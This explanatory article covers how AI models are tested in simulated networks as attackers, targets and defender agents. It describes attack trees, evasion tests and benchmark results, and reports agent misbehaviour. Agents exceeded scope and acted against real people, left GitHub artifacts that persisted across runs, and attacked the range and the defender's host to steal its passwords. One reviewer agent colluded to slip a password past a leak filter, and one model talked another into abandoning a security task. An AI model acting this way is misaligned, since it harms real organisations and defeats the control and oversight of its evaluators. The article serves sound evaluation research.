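# Testing AI models as attackers and as targets in simulated computer networks

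## What is a cyber range, and why are AI models tested in one?

A cyber range is a closed, simulated computer network in which attacks can run without harming real systems. Armed forces and researchers have built such networks since the early 2000s, mostly to train people and test security products. AI developers and government institutes now also test language models in them, often before release, to learn how much of a break-in a model can carry out by itself.

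The Last Ones, a range built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), imitates a company's internal network. The model gets a command line and the security-testing tools of Kali Linux (a version of the Linux operating system), and is told to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The task has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and take software apart to see how it works. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do the same. A language model only produces text, so a layer of software around it, the harness, passes each command to the machine and feeds the output back. The model then decides what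 to try next. A run is one attempt, from a fresh start until the model succeeds or reaches a set limit.

Other ranges look quite different, and the official definition is broad enough to include them. *Cyber Ranges*, by the US standards agency NIST, defines a range as any interactive representation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications that connects to a simulated internet, and allows a mix of real hardware and virtual machines. Researchers who test attacking agents often want something narrower. *RangeFactory* (2026), which presents a system for building ranges automatically, reserves the term "multi-hop" for ranges in which the attacker must use machines it has already compromised to reach targets in separate parts of the network.

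### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe intrusions with a shared vocabulary called ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its top level consists of "tactics", an attacker's reasons for taking an action. MITRE currently lists 15 tactics for company networks.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
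| Resource Development | The means to support the operation |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code |
| Persistence | To keep the access already won |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | To hide, and to look like normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | To break security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is going on |
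| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | A picture of the surroundings |
| Lateral Movement | To move through the network |
| Collection | Data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | A channel for steering compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | To take data out |
| Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

An intruder usually goes through this list more than once, because each newly compromised machine brings another round of discovery, credential theft and movement. The chain of steps from the starting position to the goal is called an attack path, and a path is "planted" if the range's designers put it there on purpose.

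Most of what follows concerns the middle and end of the list. A foothold is the access an attacker already has to a machine or part of the network when a stage begins. Lateral movement means spreading from there to other machines in the same network. It does not always require special software. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders may use legitimate credentials and tools already in the operating system, which can be harder to spot.

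Companies try to catch this with endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block a process or isolate the machine. Evasion is completing an attack step without being detected or blocked by such tools. Operational security is the wider discipline of staying hidden throughout an operation, so an attacker can evade one alarm and still fail at it. ATT&CK used to have a single tactic called Defense Evasion, which covered both disguising an attack and switching off the security software. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, so the code has a narrower meaning in new reports than in old ones.

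Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. In ATT&CK, the encryption falls under the Impact tactic. Many ransomware gangs also steal the data first, which falls under Exfiltration, and threaten to publish it.

### From military testbeds to CyberBattleSim

An early predecessor of today's ranges is LARIAT, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory created in 2002. It improved on a testbed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used to evaluate intrusion-detection software in 1998 and 1999. LARIAT's distinctive feature was its artificial users, which browsed the web and worked in office programs while testers attacked the network. Each user's behavior followed a Markov model, in which the probability of the next action depends only on the current state. These users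 mattered because detection software has more trouble picking out an attack among ordinary traffic.

The laboratory later wrote LLSIM, a fully virtual successor that ran on a single computer and scaled better. But LLSIM generated no network packets, the small units in which data travel, so it could not replace LARIAT for some tests of detection software. Range designers still face this trade-off between convenience and realism.

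DARPA's National Cyber Range was inspired by the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, where units rehearse combat under close observation. Many senior officials doubted that cyber operations were reliable, partly because they had no neutral way to test the tools. The planners therefore preferred a small, heavily instrumented network of fewer than 1,000 nodes, where experiments could be repeated. The range's successor, a Defense Department complex with sites in several states, can now run environments with thousands of machines.

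Automated contestants came next. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, specialised programs scanned machines, installed patches and competed head to head on a purpose-built isolated network, as Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues recount in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a toolkit for testing whether an agent could learn to move through a network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for success.

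CyberBattleSim reduces a network to a graph. The attacker owns one node at the start and sees only what it has discovered so far. On each turn it chooses among three kinds of action: a local attack on a node it owns, a remote attack on another node, or a connection to another node. Capturing a node earns a reward equal to its value, and a database server is worth more than a test machine. Each weakness in the network is just a short description with three parts:

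- a logical condition that determines which nodes have the weakness;
- a probability that an attempt to exploit it succeeds;
- an outcome, such as leaked credentials or ownership of the node.

A simple defender detects attacks with preset probabilities and responds by reinstalling infected nodes, which takes several turns.

In Microsoft's toy example, the best strategy takes over the whole network in about 20 actions, and human players needed about 50 on their first try. An agent that acted at random was only partway through a demonstration after about 500 steps. Many of those steps were wasted on firewalls and wrong credentials, and Microsoft noted that such failed attempts should quickly set off alarms on a real network. On a benchmark of similar toy networks, some learning algorithms reached human level with practice, while others still struggled after 50 rounds. An agent can improve just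 by memorising one fixed network, so the researchers also moved agents between networks of different sizes. An agent trained on a network of size 4 did very well on one of size 10.

In CyberBattleSim, an agent picks "exploit this weakness" from a menu, and the program decides at random, with weighted odds, whether it works. No exploit actually runs. Researchers can use this to study planning on a map of a network, or how the network's layout helps or hinders an intruder. They cannot use it to test whether an agent would notice the weakness unprompted, write a command that works, or understand the error message when a command fails. In a range built from real operating systems, the agent types commands into Windows or Linux machines, which respond as they would in an office.

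Microsoft called its simulation "simplistic" and considered that an advantage, because a criminal could not directly use an agent that has only learned to pick actions from an abstract menu. But that simplicity also makes the simulation weaker evidence about real attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that skills learned in such simulators do not transfer to production systems. They also argue that the simulators leave out much of what an intruder meets in a company, including monitoring software and Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions across many corporate networks. The gap between simulators and real networks became pressing with language models, because they can write real commands.

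### Why single puzzles stopped being enough

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, first by questioning them in chat, then with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), and later in ranges. A CTF is a security puzzle in which the player connects to a vulnerable system, usually a single server, and has to find a hidden string called the flag. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that CTFs are useful because evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release, and a computer can grade a CTF by checking whether the string matches. Puzzles from public competitions also come with a record of how long human players took, but their solutions are published too, and a model may have seen them in training. AISI commissioned its own puzzles alongside the public ones.

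Models then began to solve most CTF challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues collected figures from earlier work showing that success rates on competition-style CTFs rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench, a standard set of these challenges, on the first attempt. In AISI's collection, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, completed 73% of the expert-level tasks.

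A test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. AISI encountered this problem in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. AISI's longest self-contained task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Success rates without the cap are too high for the calculation to work, but the cap makes the estimates understate what the models can do.

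Harder puzzles would have helped for a while, but Ghanem had a more basic complaint, that the puzzles leave out much of the work of attacking a real network. A typical CTF runs on a handful of Linux containers, lightweight packages that share one operating system. The containers are all visible to one another, so a quick scan reveals nearly the whole layout. There are few false trails and seldom any monitoring that would catch a careless player. In a corporate network, the attacker has to explore, abandon routes that lead nowhere, and remember that a weakness in one part of the network might give access to another. Much of this is tedious, so competitions for human players leave it out, but Ghanem thought it was probably where AI models would hit bottlenecks.

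A high score on single steps is a poor predictor of success on a long chain. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If it can notice each failure and retry once with the same odds, its chance of getting past a given step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing the chain rises to about 92%. These numbers are invented, and real second attempts often fail for the same reason as the first. Still, the ability to recover from a mistake can matter more than skill at any one step, and one-step puzzles hardly measure that ability.

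The distinction between puzzles and ranges is less sharp than this suggests. Ghanem granted that one could fix each defect of a CTF separately, for example by adding a monitor or a decoy machine, and attributed the defects largely to habit and to the infrastructure people use. Some ranges still score an attacker by the flags it collects. AISI's early ranges also omitted the initial break-in, active defenders, and any penalty for setting off alerts.

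Ranges can also become too easy for newer models. AISI then built harder ones with stronger security controls. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of these, which contained no planted attack path. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Safeguards-off testing removes the public product's refusals, filters or monitoring, so it measures what a model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get it to do.

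### Who runs the tests, and which side the model is on

A model can be the target in a simulation as well as the attacker. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes some simulations that test a model's potential for misuse in cyber operations and others that test its resilience when attackers target it. Irregular, a security company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, described this work when it announced $80 million in funding. SiliconANGLE reported the funding on 17 September 2025 in *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models*.

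The two tests measure different things, since a model's skill at breaking into networks may not predict how easily it can be manipulated. An AI model can also serve as a defender agent, protecting the simulated network while another model attacks it. CyberBattleSim's defender followed fixed probabilities, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used language models, which could watch for the intruder and change the network's defences during the attack.

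Irregular does much of its work for AI laboratories. It says that OpenAI cites its evaluations in the published safety documents for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Google DeepMind researchers have used its platform. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have tested models in its environments, according to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, an interview with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo. AISI tests models from several developers for the British government. SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes a note from the institute thanking SpecterOps for designing and building its ranges.

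Independent researchers have more ranges to choose from than they did a few years ago. MHBench is an open-source platform for building multi-machine ranges, and Hack The Box, a training company, rents out practice networks that both people and AI agents can use. *RangeFactory* takes many existing environments that each have a single vulnerability and automatically links them into networks. It has produced 1,148 ranges from 287 distinct attack chains.

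Commercial interests are common in this field. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has nine authors. Three work for CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied its most realistic scenarios, and most of the others work for Alias Robotics, whose model was among those tested. A firm that sells ranges or AI defenders gains when a study concludes that older tests are too easy, though this does not make the measurements wrong.

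## How is an attack scenario built and run?

Designers often start from attacks that have already happened. CyScenarioBench, a private set of multi-stage scenarios built by Irregular, takes shape in four steps. The designers analyse real incidents, then extract the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they worked under. They formalise these as attack trees. Finally, they build a fresh environment that resembles a real organisation but that no model can have met in training. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains this method but contains no actual scenario, since publishing one would spoil it. An invented company with four machines is enough to show how it works:

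- a web server that faces the internet;
- an employee's workstation;
- a file server with internal documents;
- a database server with customer records.

The attacker wants to copy one customer record.

### From an incident to an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps. The goal, called the root, is at the top. Subgoals are beneath it, joined by "and" if the attacker needs all of them and by "or" if any one is enough. The basic actions at the bottom are called leaves.

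In the example, the attacker needs a position inside the network and a way into the database. There are two ways to get the position: break in through the web server (A) or trick the employee into giving up access to the workstation (B). There are also two ways into the database: find its password in a document on the file server (C) or exploit a flaw in the database software (D). The whole tree is then

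goal = (A or B) and (C or D).

Four combinations are each just enough to reach the goal: AC, AD, BC and BD. Amenaza's *Acme Attack Scenarios*, a page about attack-tree software, calls each minimal set an "attack scenario" or "cut set". (Irregular uses "scenario" more loosely, for a whole simulated operation.) The tree also shows how a change to the network affects the attack. If the company deletes the document with the password, AC and BC no longer work, but AD and BD still do.

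The formula leaves out the order and circumstances of the steps, so Irregular's trees also record each step's preconditions, dependencies, constraints and required skills. Before step C, for instance, the attacker must control a machine that can connect to the file server. An evaluator can use this information to compare each decision with the options available at the time. Irregular counts impossible moves, such as trying to use a password the model has never found. It also records wrong choices at a branch, plans that lead nowhere, poor troubleshooting and cases where the model loses track of what it has done.

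CyScenarioBench tests models at three levels.

| Level | What the model has to do | In the four-machine company | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Use one basic skill | Find the password among the file server's documents | No sequencing or adaptation |
| Path | Complete several steps along one branch of the tree | Go from the web server to the file server to the database | Covers only part of an operation |
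| Campaign | Carry out a full attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Get the record by any route | Hard to design, and a leak would spoil it |

If a model can find the password when that is the whole task but misses it partway through an attack path, it probably has trouble connecting the steps. When Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* announced the company's scenario suite, every model tested had failed every scenario. Results have improved quickly since then, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once.

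### Making the network believable

The environments in CyScenarioBench contain working websites, login portals and internal wikis, along with the old systems and configuration mistakes that companies accumulate. Monitoring tools react to what the model does. Simulated employees answer its messages, and how easy they are to fool depends on their role in the company. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a login from the recording of a simulated meeting.

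Ghanem stresses that the parts of a range should fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of another part of the network, which would help an attacker who reads it carefully. He thinks tools that generate ranges automatically from a stock of components tend to lose such connections. SpecterOps, which builds ranges for AISI, bases them on attack paths its staff have used in clients' networks. Each of its scenarios has a known way to finish, but the model can use any method.

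Designers also have to choose between containers and full virtual machines. CyScenarioBench runs on containers, which are relatively easy to set up. AISI chose virtual machines because it wanted Windows and other non-Linux systems, close control over the network and realistic monitoring. Ghanem acknowledged that building with virtual machines takes many more skills, and that the people who have them are mostly busy defending real networks.

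Irregular accepts that no simulation fully reproduces the complexity, defences and people of a real company. The simulated employees are probably the part whose realism is least certain. Irregular says their decisions reflect behaviour that security researchers have observed, but it has published no comparison with real staff.

### Smaller tasks that isolate one skill

Irregular also gives models well-scoped tasks with a single objective, which it calls Atomic Challenges. Irregular divides them into three families:

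- Network attack simulation places the model among several simulated devices and gives it an objective there. It isolates situational awareness, which means the ability to analyse unfamiliar surroundings, plan and react when circumstances change.
- Vulnerability research and exploitation tests whether the model can find a security flaw and make use of it. The designers remove other solutions, such as logging in with stolen credentials.
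- Evasion isolates the ability to do a job unnoticed while security software, such as EDR, watches the system.

In the four-machine company, an exploitation task might consist of the database server alone, with no password to steal. For an evasion task, the designers could install EDR on the workstation and require an action that would be trivial on an unmonitored machine. A network simulation would keep all four machines but make each flaw easy to exploit, so that the hard part is finding a way through the network.

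Separate scores are useful because a model can be much better at one skill than another. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both network attack simulation and exploitation but only 52% in evasion, a gap that a combined score would have hidden.

Even the evasion tasks cover only part of operational security, which in Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, the list of skills behind these tests, also includes adapting to a particular target's defences, leaving little evidence for investigators and concealing who was responsible. Irregular leaves general planning and orchestration off the list because they are not specific to cybersecurity, although it notes that weakness in them often holds AI systems back. Longer scenarios test those abilities better.

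### What happens during a run

At the start, evaluators give the model a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools. OpenAI (2026) describes the prompt for an AISI test in July 2026. The prompt told the agents that they were security experts in a capture-the-flag contest and had to break into three linked networks to find the last flag. It identified the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI had also given the agents access to the open internet, but the prompt did not explain how they could use it.

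If a test's prompt is faulty, a failure reveals little about the model's skill. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in some runs of that test, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended scope. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works. AISI notes that Inspect Cyber, its software for building such tests, encourages these checks and can produce variants of one test with different prompts.

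Researchers can also vary how much the prompt reveals. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark with eight simulated company networks, uses three versions of each prompt. The sparsest gives only the address of the entry point, the next adds a map of the network, and the fullest adds specific weaknesses and other hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed best, and its success rate rose from 31.7% with the sparsest prompt to 46.3% with the fullest. The map alone made little difference for several models, because they still had to work out which machines mattered. Only 43 of the 156 machines were on an attack path, and the models wasted many steps on the other 113, which were decoys.

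The harness then passes commands and results back and forth. Developers build their harnesses differently, so Liu and colleagues wrote an adapter for each one to give them all the same instructions and limits. Every agent worked from a similar attacking machine with the same set of security tools. The system also recorded why each run ended, to separate a model's failures from technical faults. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons, and the researchers excluded those runs from its score. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring skill, but a measure of what an ordinary user could get the model to do would have to include them.

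Every test also needs a stopping point. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours for each network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed 60 minutes on the MHBench ranges but set no limit on the most realistic ones. A limit keeps costs down and makes runs comparable, but it can also make a slow model fail because it runs out of time. In AgentCyberRange, runs with GLM-5.1 lasted 111 minutes on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.5, so the two-hour limit probably cut off GLM-5.1 more often.

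Evaluators need proof of success that a model cannot make up. Irregular hides a flag, usually a long random string, in a file, in memory or elsewhere. The run counts as a success if the flag appears in a command, in a command's output or in the model's own text. For the four-machine company, the flag could be a random string inside the customer record. But with a single flag, a model that reached the file server gets the same result as one that never got in. AgentCyberRange therefore checks for markers on every machine, including some in places that only an administrator can reach. On their most realistic ranges, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count the machines the attacker gained full control of.

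Some tests in FrontierCyber, an Irregular benchmark that uses real software and devices, rely on subtler evidence. In these tests, the model can reach a phone only through the phone's browser. The evaluators install an app with a distinctive name, which a browser has no legitimate way to discover. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal. The benchmark gives separate credit for such partial progress, and human experts review the cases that software cannot settle. Ghanem also wanted ranges to check for effects, such as whether the attacker got data out of the network or changed the behaviour of industrial equipment.

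After a run, the evaluators reset the network so that nothing left over from one attempt can help the next.

### The main design choices and what they cost

The same four machines can support quite different tests.

| Choice | Setting in the four-machine company | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack path | Planted: the designers leave the database password on the file server | The model can find a route that someone prepared |
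| | Unplanted: four ordinary, up-to-date machines | The model can find a route that nobody prepared |
| Starting point | Outside, facing the web server | The model can get in and then reach the database |
| | Foothold on the workstation | The model can spread from a machine it already has |
| Internet | On | The model can do it with any tools and documentation it finds online |
| | Off | The model can do it with the tools provided and what it already knows |
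| Publication | Public: the network and its solution are online | The model can do it, perhaps partly from memory |
| | Private | The model can probably do it without having seen the answer |
| Defence | Passive: the machines keep logs, but nothing reacts | The model can reach the record, however noisily |
| | Automated: software blocks suspicious actions by fixed rules | The model can get past those rules |
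| | Live: a defender can isolate the workstation or change the password | The model can cope with an opponent who responds |

If the designers plant an attack path, they know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, and they can place markers along the route. However, a real company may not have such a convenient weakness. Without a planted path, a success is stronger evidence, but a failure is harder to interpret. If no model reaches the customer record, the models may be too weak, or the four machines may be secure.

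Irregular plants no vulnerabilities in FrontierCyber's challenges, so it has to predict how hard each one is and correct the estimate after seeing what models achieve. The difficulty also changes over time, as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which the model got its first lead from a bug fix that the software's developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in one report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the next, but the set of challenges had changed in between, so the increase does not mean that the model had improved.

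The starting point determines how much a test can show about the later stages of an attack. Suppose a model gets through the web server in 30% of runs and, once inside, reaches the record half the time. Starting from outside, it succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of runs, and only about six runs in 20 get far enough to test lateral movement. If it starts on the workstation, and the rest of the attack is equally hard from there, it succeeds in 50%. Two sound tests of the same model can therefore produce very different success rates.

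AISI's early ranges started the attacker with a foothold in the network because, Ghanem explained, attackers have many ways to gain initial access and AISI wanted to study what happens next. TechInformed's headline *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* omits this condition. The article reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, but only after evaluators had given it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network.

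Internet access makes a test more realistic, since human attackers can download tools and look things up. AISI allowed it for this reason. But a model with internet access may also look up the answer, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions. Internet access also makes resetting the simulated network between runs less effective. AISI found that one agent in its July test left messages and accounts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and that later agents found and used them. The reset could not remove them, so the runs were no longer independent. Some agents in that test also acted against real people and organisations. Internet access used to be the default in AISI's ranges, but AISI now requires a justification for it.

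Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot memorise the solutions, but models may already know the techniques involved. If the designers rename the four machines and move the password, a memorised solution stops working, but a familiar method of searching a file server still works. Privacy also makes the results harder to check. Irregular reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios, then used 10 when it compared that model with GPT-6 Astra, and neither report explains the change. Outsiders can inspect AgentCyberRange and repeat its tests, but it will become less useful if future models train on its contents.

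Defences make a scenario more realistic but less consistent from run to run. Passive logging is the easiest to repeat, and evaluators can read the logs afterwards to judge whether a real security team would have noticed the attack. Automated defences can be nearly as repeatable. Some networks in AgentCyberRange run antivirus software that blocks suspicious programs, and have machines that restart from time to time, so an attacker must be able to regain access. Irregular suggests that FrontierCyber could also require the model to reach its goal without triggering specified alerts.

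When a network has a live defender, the attacker's score also depends on the defender's skill. Some AgentCyberRange networks include a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or conspicuous scanning. Suppose the defender in the four-machine company notices the intruder on the file server and changes the database password. A model that would have succeeded against passive logging now fails unless it finds the flaw in the database software. The same model might have succeeded against a slower defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a defender agent, which let them estimate how much that particular defender changed the outcome.

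## What does it mean for a model to be the victim or the defender?

When a model breaks into a simulated company, the other side may be a set of machines that never react, a second model playing an employee, or a model guarding the network. In other tests, the victim is an AI system, such as an assistant that reads the company's email. These setups measure different abilities, and a failure means something different in each, though people often treat them as the same.

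| Victim | What goes in | What evaluators measure | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive machines | An attacking model, a goal and a network that does not react | Flags collected or machines taken over | If the attacker fails, it found no route in the time allowed, or no route existed |
| A simulated employee | An attacking model, and a second model with a job and some access | Whether the employee hands over a password or other access | If the employee gives in, the attacker was persuasive or the designers made the employee gullible |
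| A network with a defender agent | An attacking model, and a defending model with administrator rights and security logs | Machines lost, and the time until the defender detects and contains the attack | If the network falls, the defender was slow or careless, or the network was too weak to save |
| An AI system | An assistant with a legitimate task, and a hostile message or document | How often the assistant does what the attacker wants, and whether it still does its own job | If the attack works, the assistant followed text that it should not have trusted |

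### Networks with nobody in them

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., April 2026) first measured how far an attacker could get with no active defender, using three tiers of increasingly realistic networks. The attacker was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, except on the two-machine network, where it was the older Opus 4.5.

| Tier | Network | Result with no defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box practice labs | 2 machines | All 5 flags in 77 minutes |
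| | 15 machines | 14 of 27 flags (52%) in about 8 hours |
| MHBench | Eight networks of 2 to 30 machines | 67 of 164 flags (41%), with 60 minutes per network |
| CYBER RANGES | Enterprise scenario, about 20 machines | 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, in 4 hours 11 minutes |
| | Military scenario, about 15 machines | Every machine, in about 48 hours over several sessions |

The researchers summarise this as attacker success of 41–100%, and conclude that static ranges offer less and less resistance to the best models. The 41% comes from MHBench, where the attacker took every flag in four of the eight networks but struggled on the larger ones, which had the same 60-minute limit. The 100% comes from the military scenario, which took two days of running time.

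In the enterprise scenario, the attacker got everywhere using default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software flaws. A score on a passive network therefore depends partly on how many such passwords the designers left in place.

These networks had no staff either. In one military run, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, but nobody was there to open them, so their failure isn't evidence of how persuasive the model is. Irregular's CyScenarioBench can test persuasion with simulated employees, but the score then depends on how gullible the designers made them.

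Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026) describes an AI agent in a role close to that of a deceived employee. In a simulated company, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post that included login details from an internal document. The reviewer first refused on security grounds, but gave in when the writer replied that management had approved the content and that failing to finish would cost the company money. The two agents then disguised the password within the post, and the company's data-leak filter missed it.

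A model in an office job dropped a sound objection because a colleague pressed it, but the colleague was another agent inside the company, which may be easier to trust than a stranger. Irregular gives no rate for this scenario, saying only that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs". Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav described a similar case in *Securing the AI Frontier*, a 2025 podcast by Sequoia Capital, which invests in the company. He said that one model, in the middle of a critical security task, decided it had worked enough and persuaded a second model to take a break too.

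### Adding a defender agent

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then put defender agents into some of the same networks. A defender has a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system, while the attacker starts with little more than an address. The defender can block traffic, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys.

On two MHBench networks, the researchers compared three ways of deploying defenders. They tried each with Opus 4.6 and with alias2-mini, a small model that Alias Robotics built to run on a customer's own computers. The attacker was always Opus 4.6.

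| Defence | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A lone defender achieved little because the attacker could use an equivalent, unprotected machine. In the larger network, one of the lone defenders guarded a database that the attacker never reached. Defending every machine reduced the attacker's success to zero, whether the work was done by one central defender or 30 separate ones. With Opus 4.6, the central defender cost $1.31 for the session and the 30 separate ones cost $63.

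These zeros are less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set every machine's firewall to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. Presumably this shut out customers and staff as well as the attacker, which a real company would call an outage. The score counted only flags, so the defenders were not penalized for this. Even the two flags that a lone defender saved on this network were saved by mistake, when it locked itself out of a web server and cut the server off from everyone else.

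The defenders were also quick, finishing their initial lockdown in 3 to 15 minutes. Without opposition, the attacker needed 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the larger network and 29 on the smaller one, so the contest was over before the attacker had captured anything.

The two scenarios from the company CYBER RANGES were harder to defend. One simulates a technology firm, and the other, which the researchers call military-grade, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker.

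| Scenario | Defender | Length | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h in total | All 15 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the enterprise scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every password in the company's central account system but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, found a new administrator password in its records, and took over the central accounts. The defence still made the attack take three times as long and limited it to 6 machines instead of 11.

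In the military scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender used its head start to remove malware left by a simulated earlier intruder and to tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours looking for a way around the block but never gained control of a machine.

This is the paper's clearest success for a defender, but the comparison is uneven. The attacker had needed about 48 hours to take the whole undefended network, but the researchers ended the defended run after less than seven, when the attacker was no longer making progress. In undefended sessions of about 4 and 10 hours, the attacker had finished with only 3 of the 15 machines each time, and in one of 11 hours it had finished with 8. The Opus 4.6 defender therefore probably saved a handful of machines in that time, rather than all 15.

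The small model's run in the same scenario is another reason for caution. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attack was coming from outside. The attacker still got nothing, mainly because the scenario already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. When a defender does almost everything wrong and still loses no machines, the result reflects the network's existing security more than the defender's skill.

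The same ambiguity affects a test by AISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed AISI's 32-step range, struggled to get into an environment that was both hardened and actively defended. Hardening alone might have stopped it.

On the enterprise network, where the defender's choices mattered more, alias2-mini had a mixed record. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. (The researchers call this ten times faster, but by those figures it is about six.) It also removed an earlier intruder's malware that Opus 4.6 had missed. But it changed no passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker ended up controlling as many machines as it did with no defender. Both models used instructions written for Opus 4.6, and the researchers suggest that better instructions would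 close the gap, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

Their headline result is that defender agents reduce attacker success to 0–55%. The upper figure seems to come from the Opus 4.6 enterprise run, where 6 machines were lost with a defender and 11 without one. That range leaves out the weaker results. Lone defenders on MHBench let the attacker take 60–70% of the flags, and alias2-mini made no difference on the enterprise network. A fairer summary is that defenders ranged from completely effective to useless, depending on where they were and what they did.

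The agents sometimes behaved unexpectedly. When the attacker could not reach its targets, it attacked the platform running the range and the defender's own machine, until the researchers prohibited this in its prompt. In one run, the attacker and the defender shared a host computer, where the attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, and used them to bypass everything the defender had done. The researchers then gave the agents separate machines. On the 15-machine practice lab, a team of attacking agents reached 19 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers accepted only 14.

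An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken any of this for hacking skill. The theft of the defender's instructions, for instance, would have looked like a heavy defeat for the defender, but it resulted from a flaw in how the researchers had set up the test. A less dramatic problem appeared in sessions of more than eight hours, when the attacker's working memory filled up and the harness condensed the older messages. The attacker then lost passwords it had found and repeated work it had done.

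Alias Robotics makes the software that ran both agents as well as the small defender model, yet the paper declares no competing interests.

### Imitating five real threat groups

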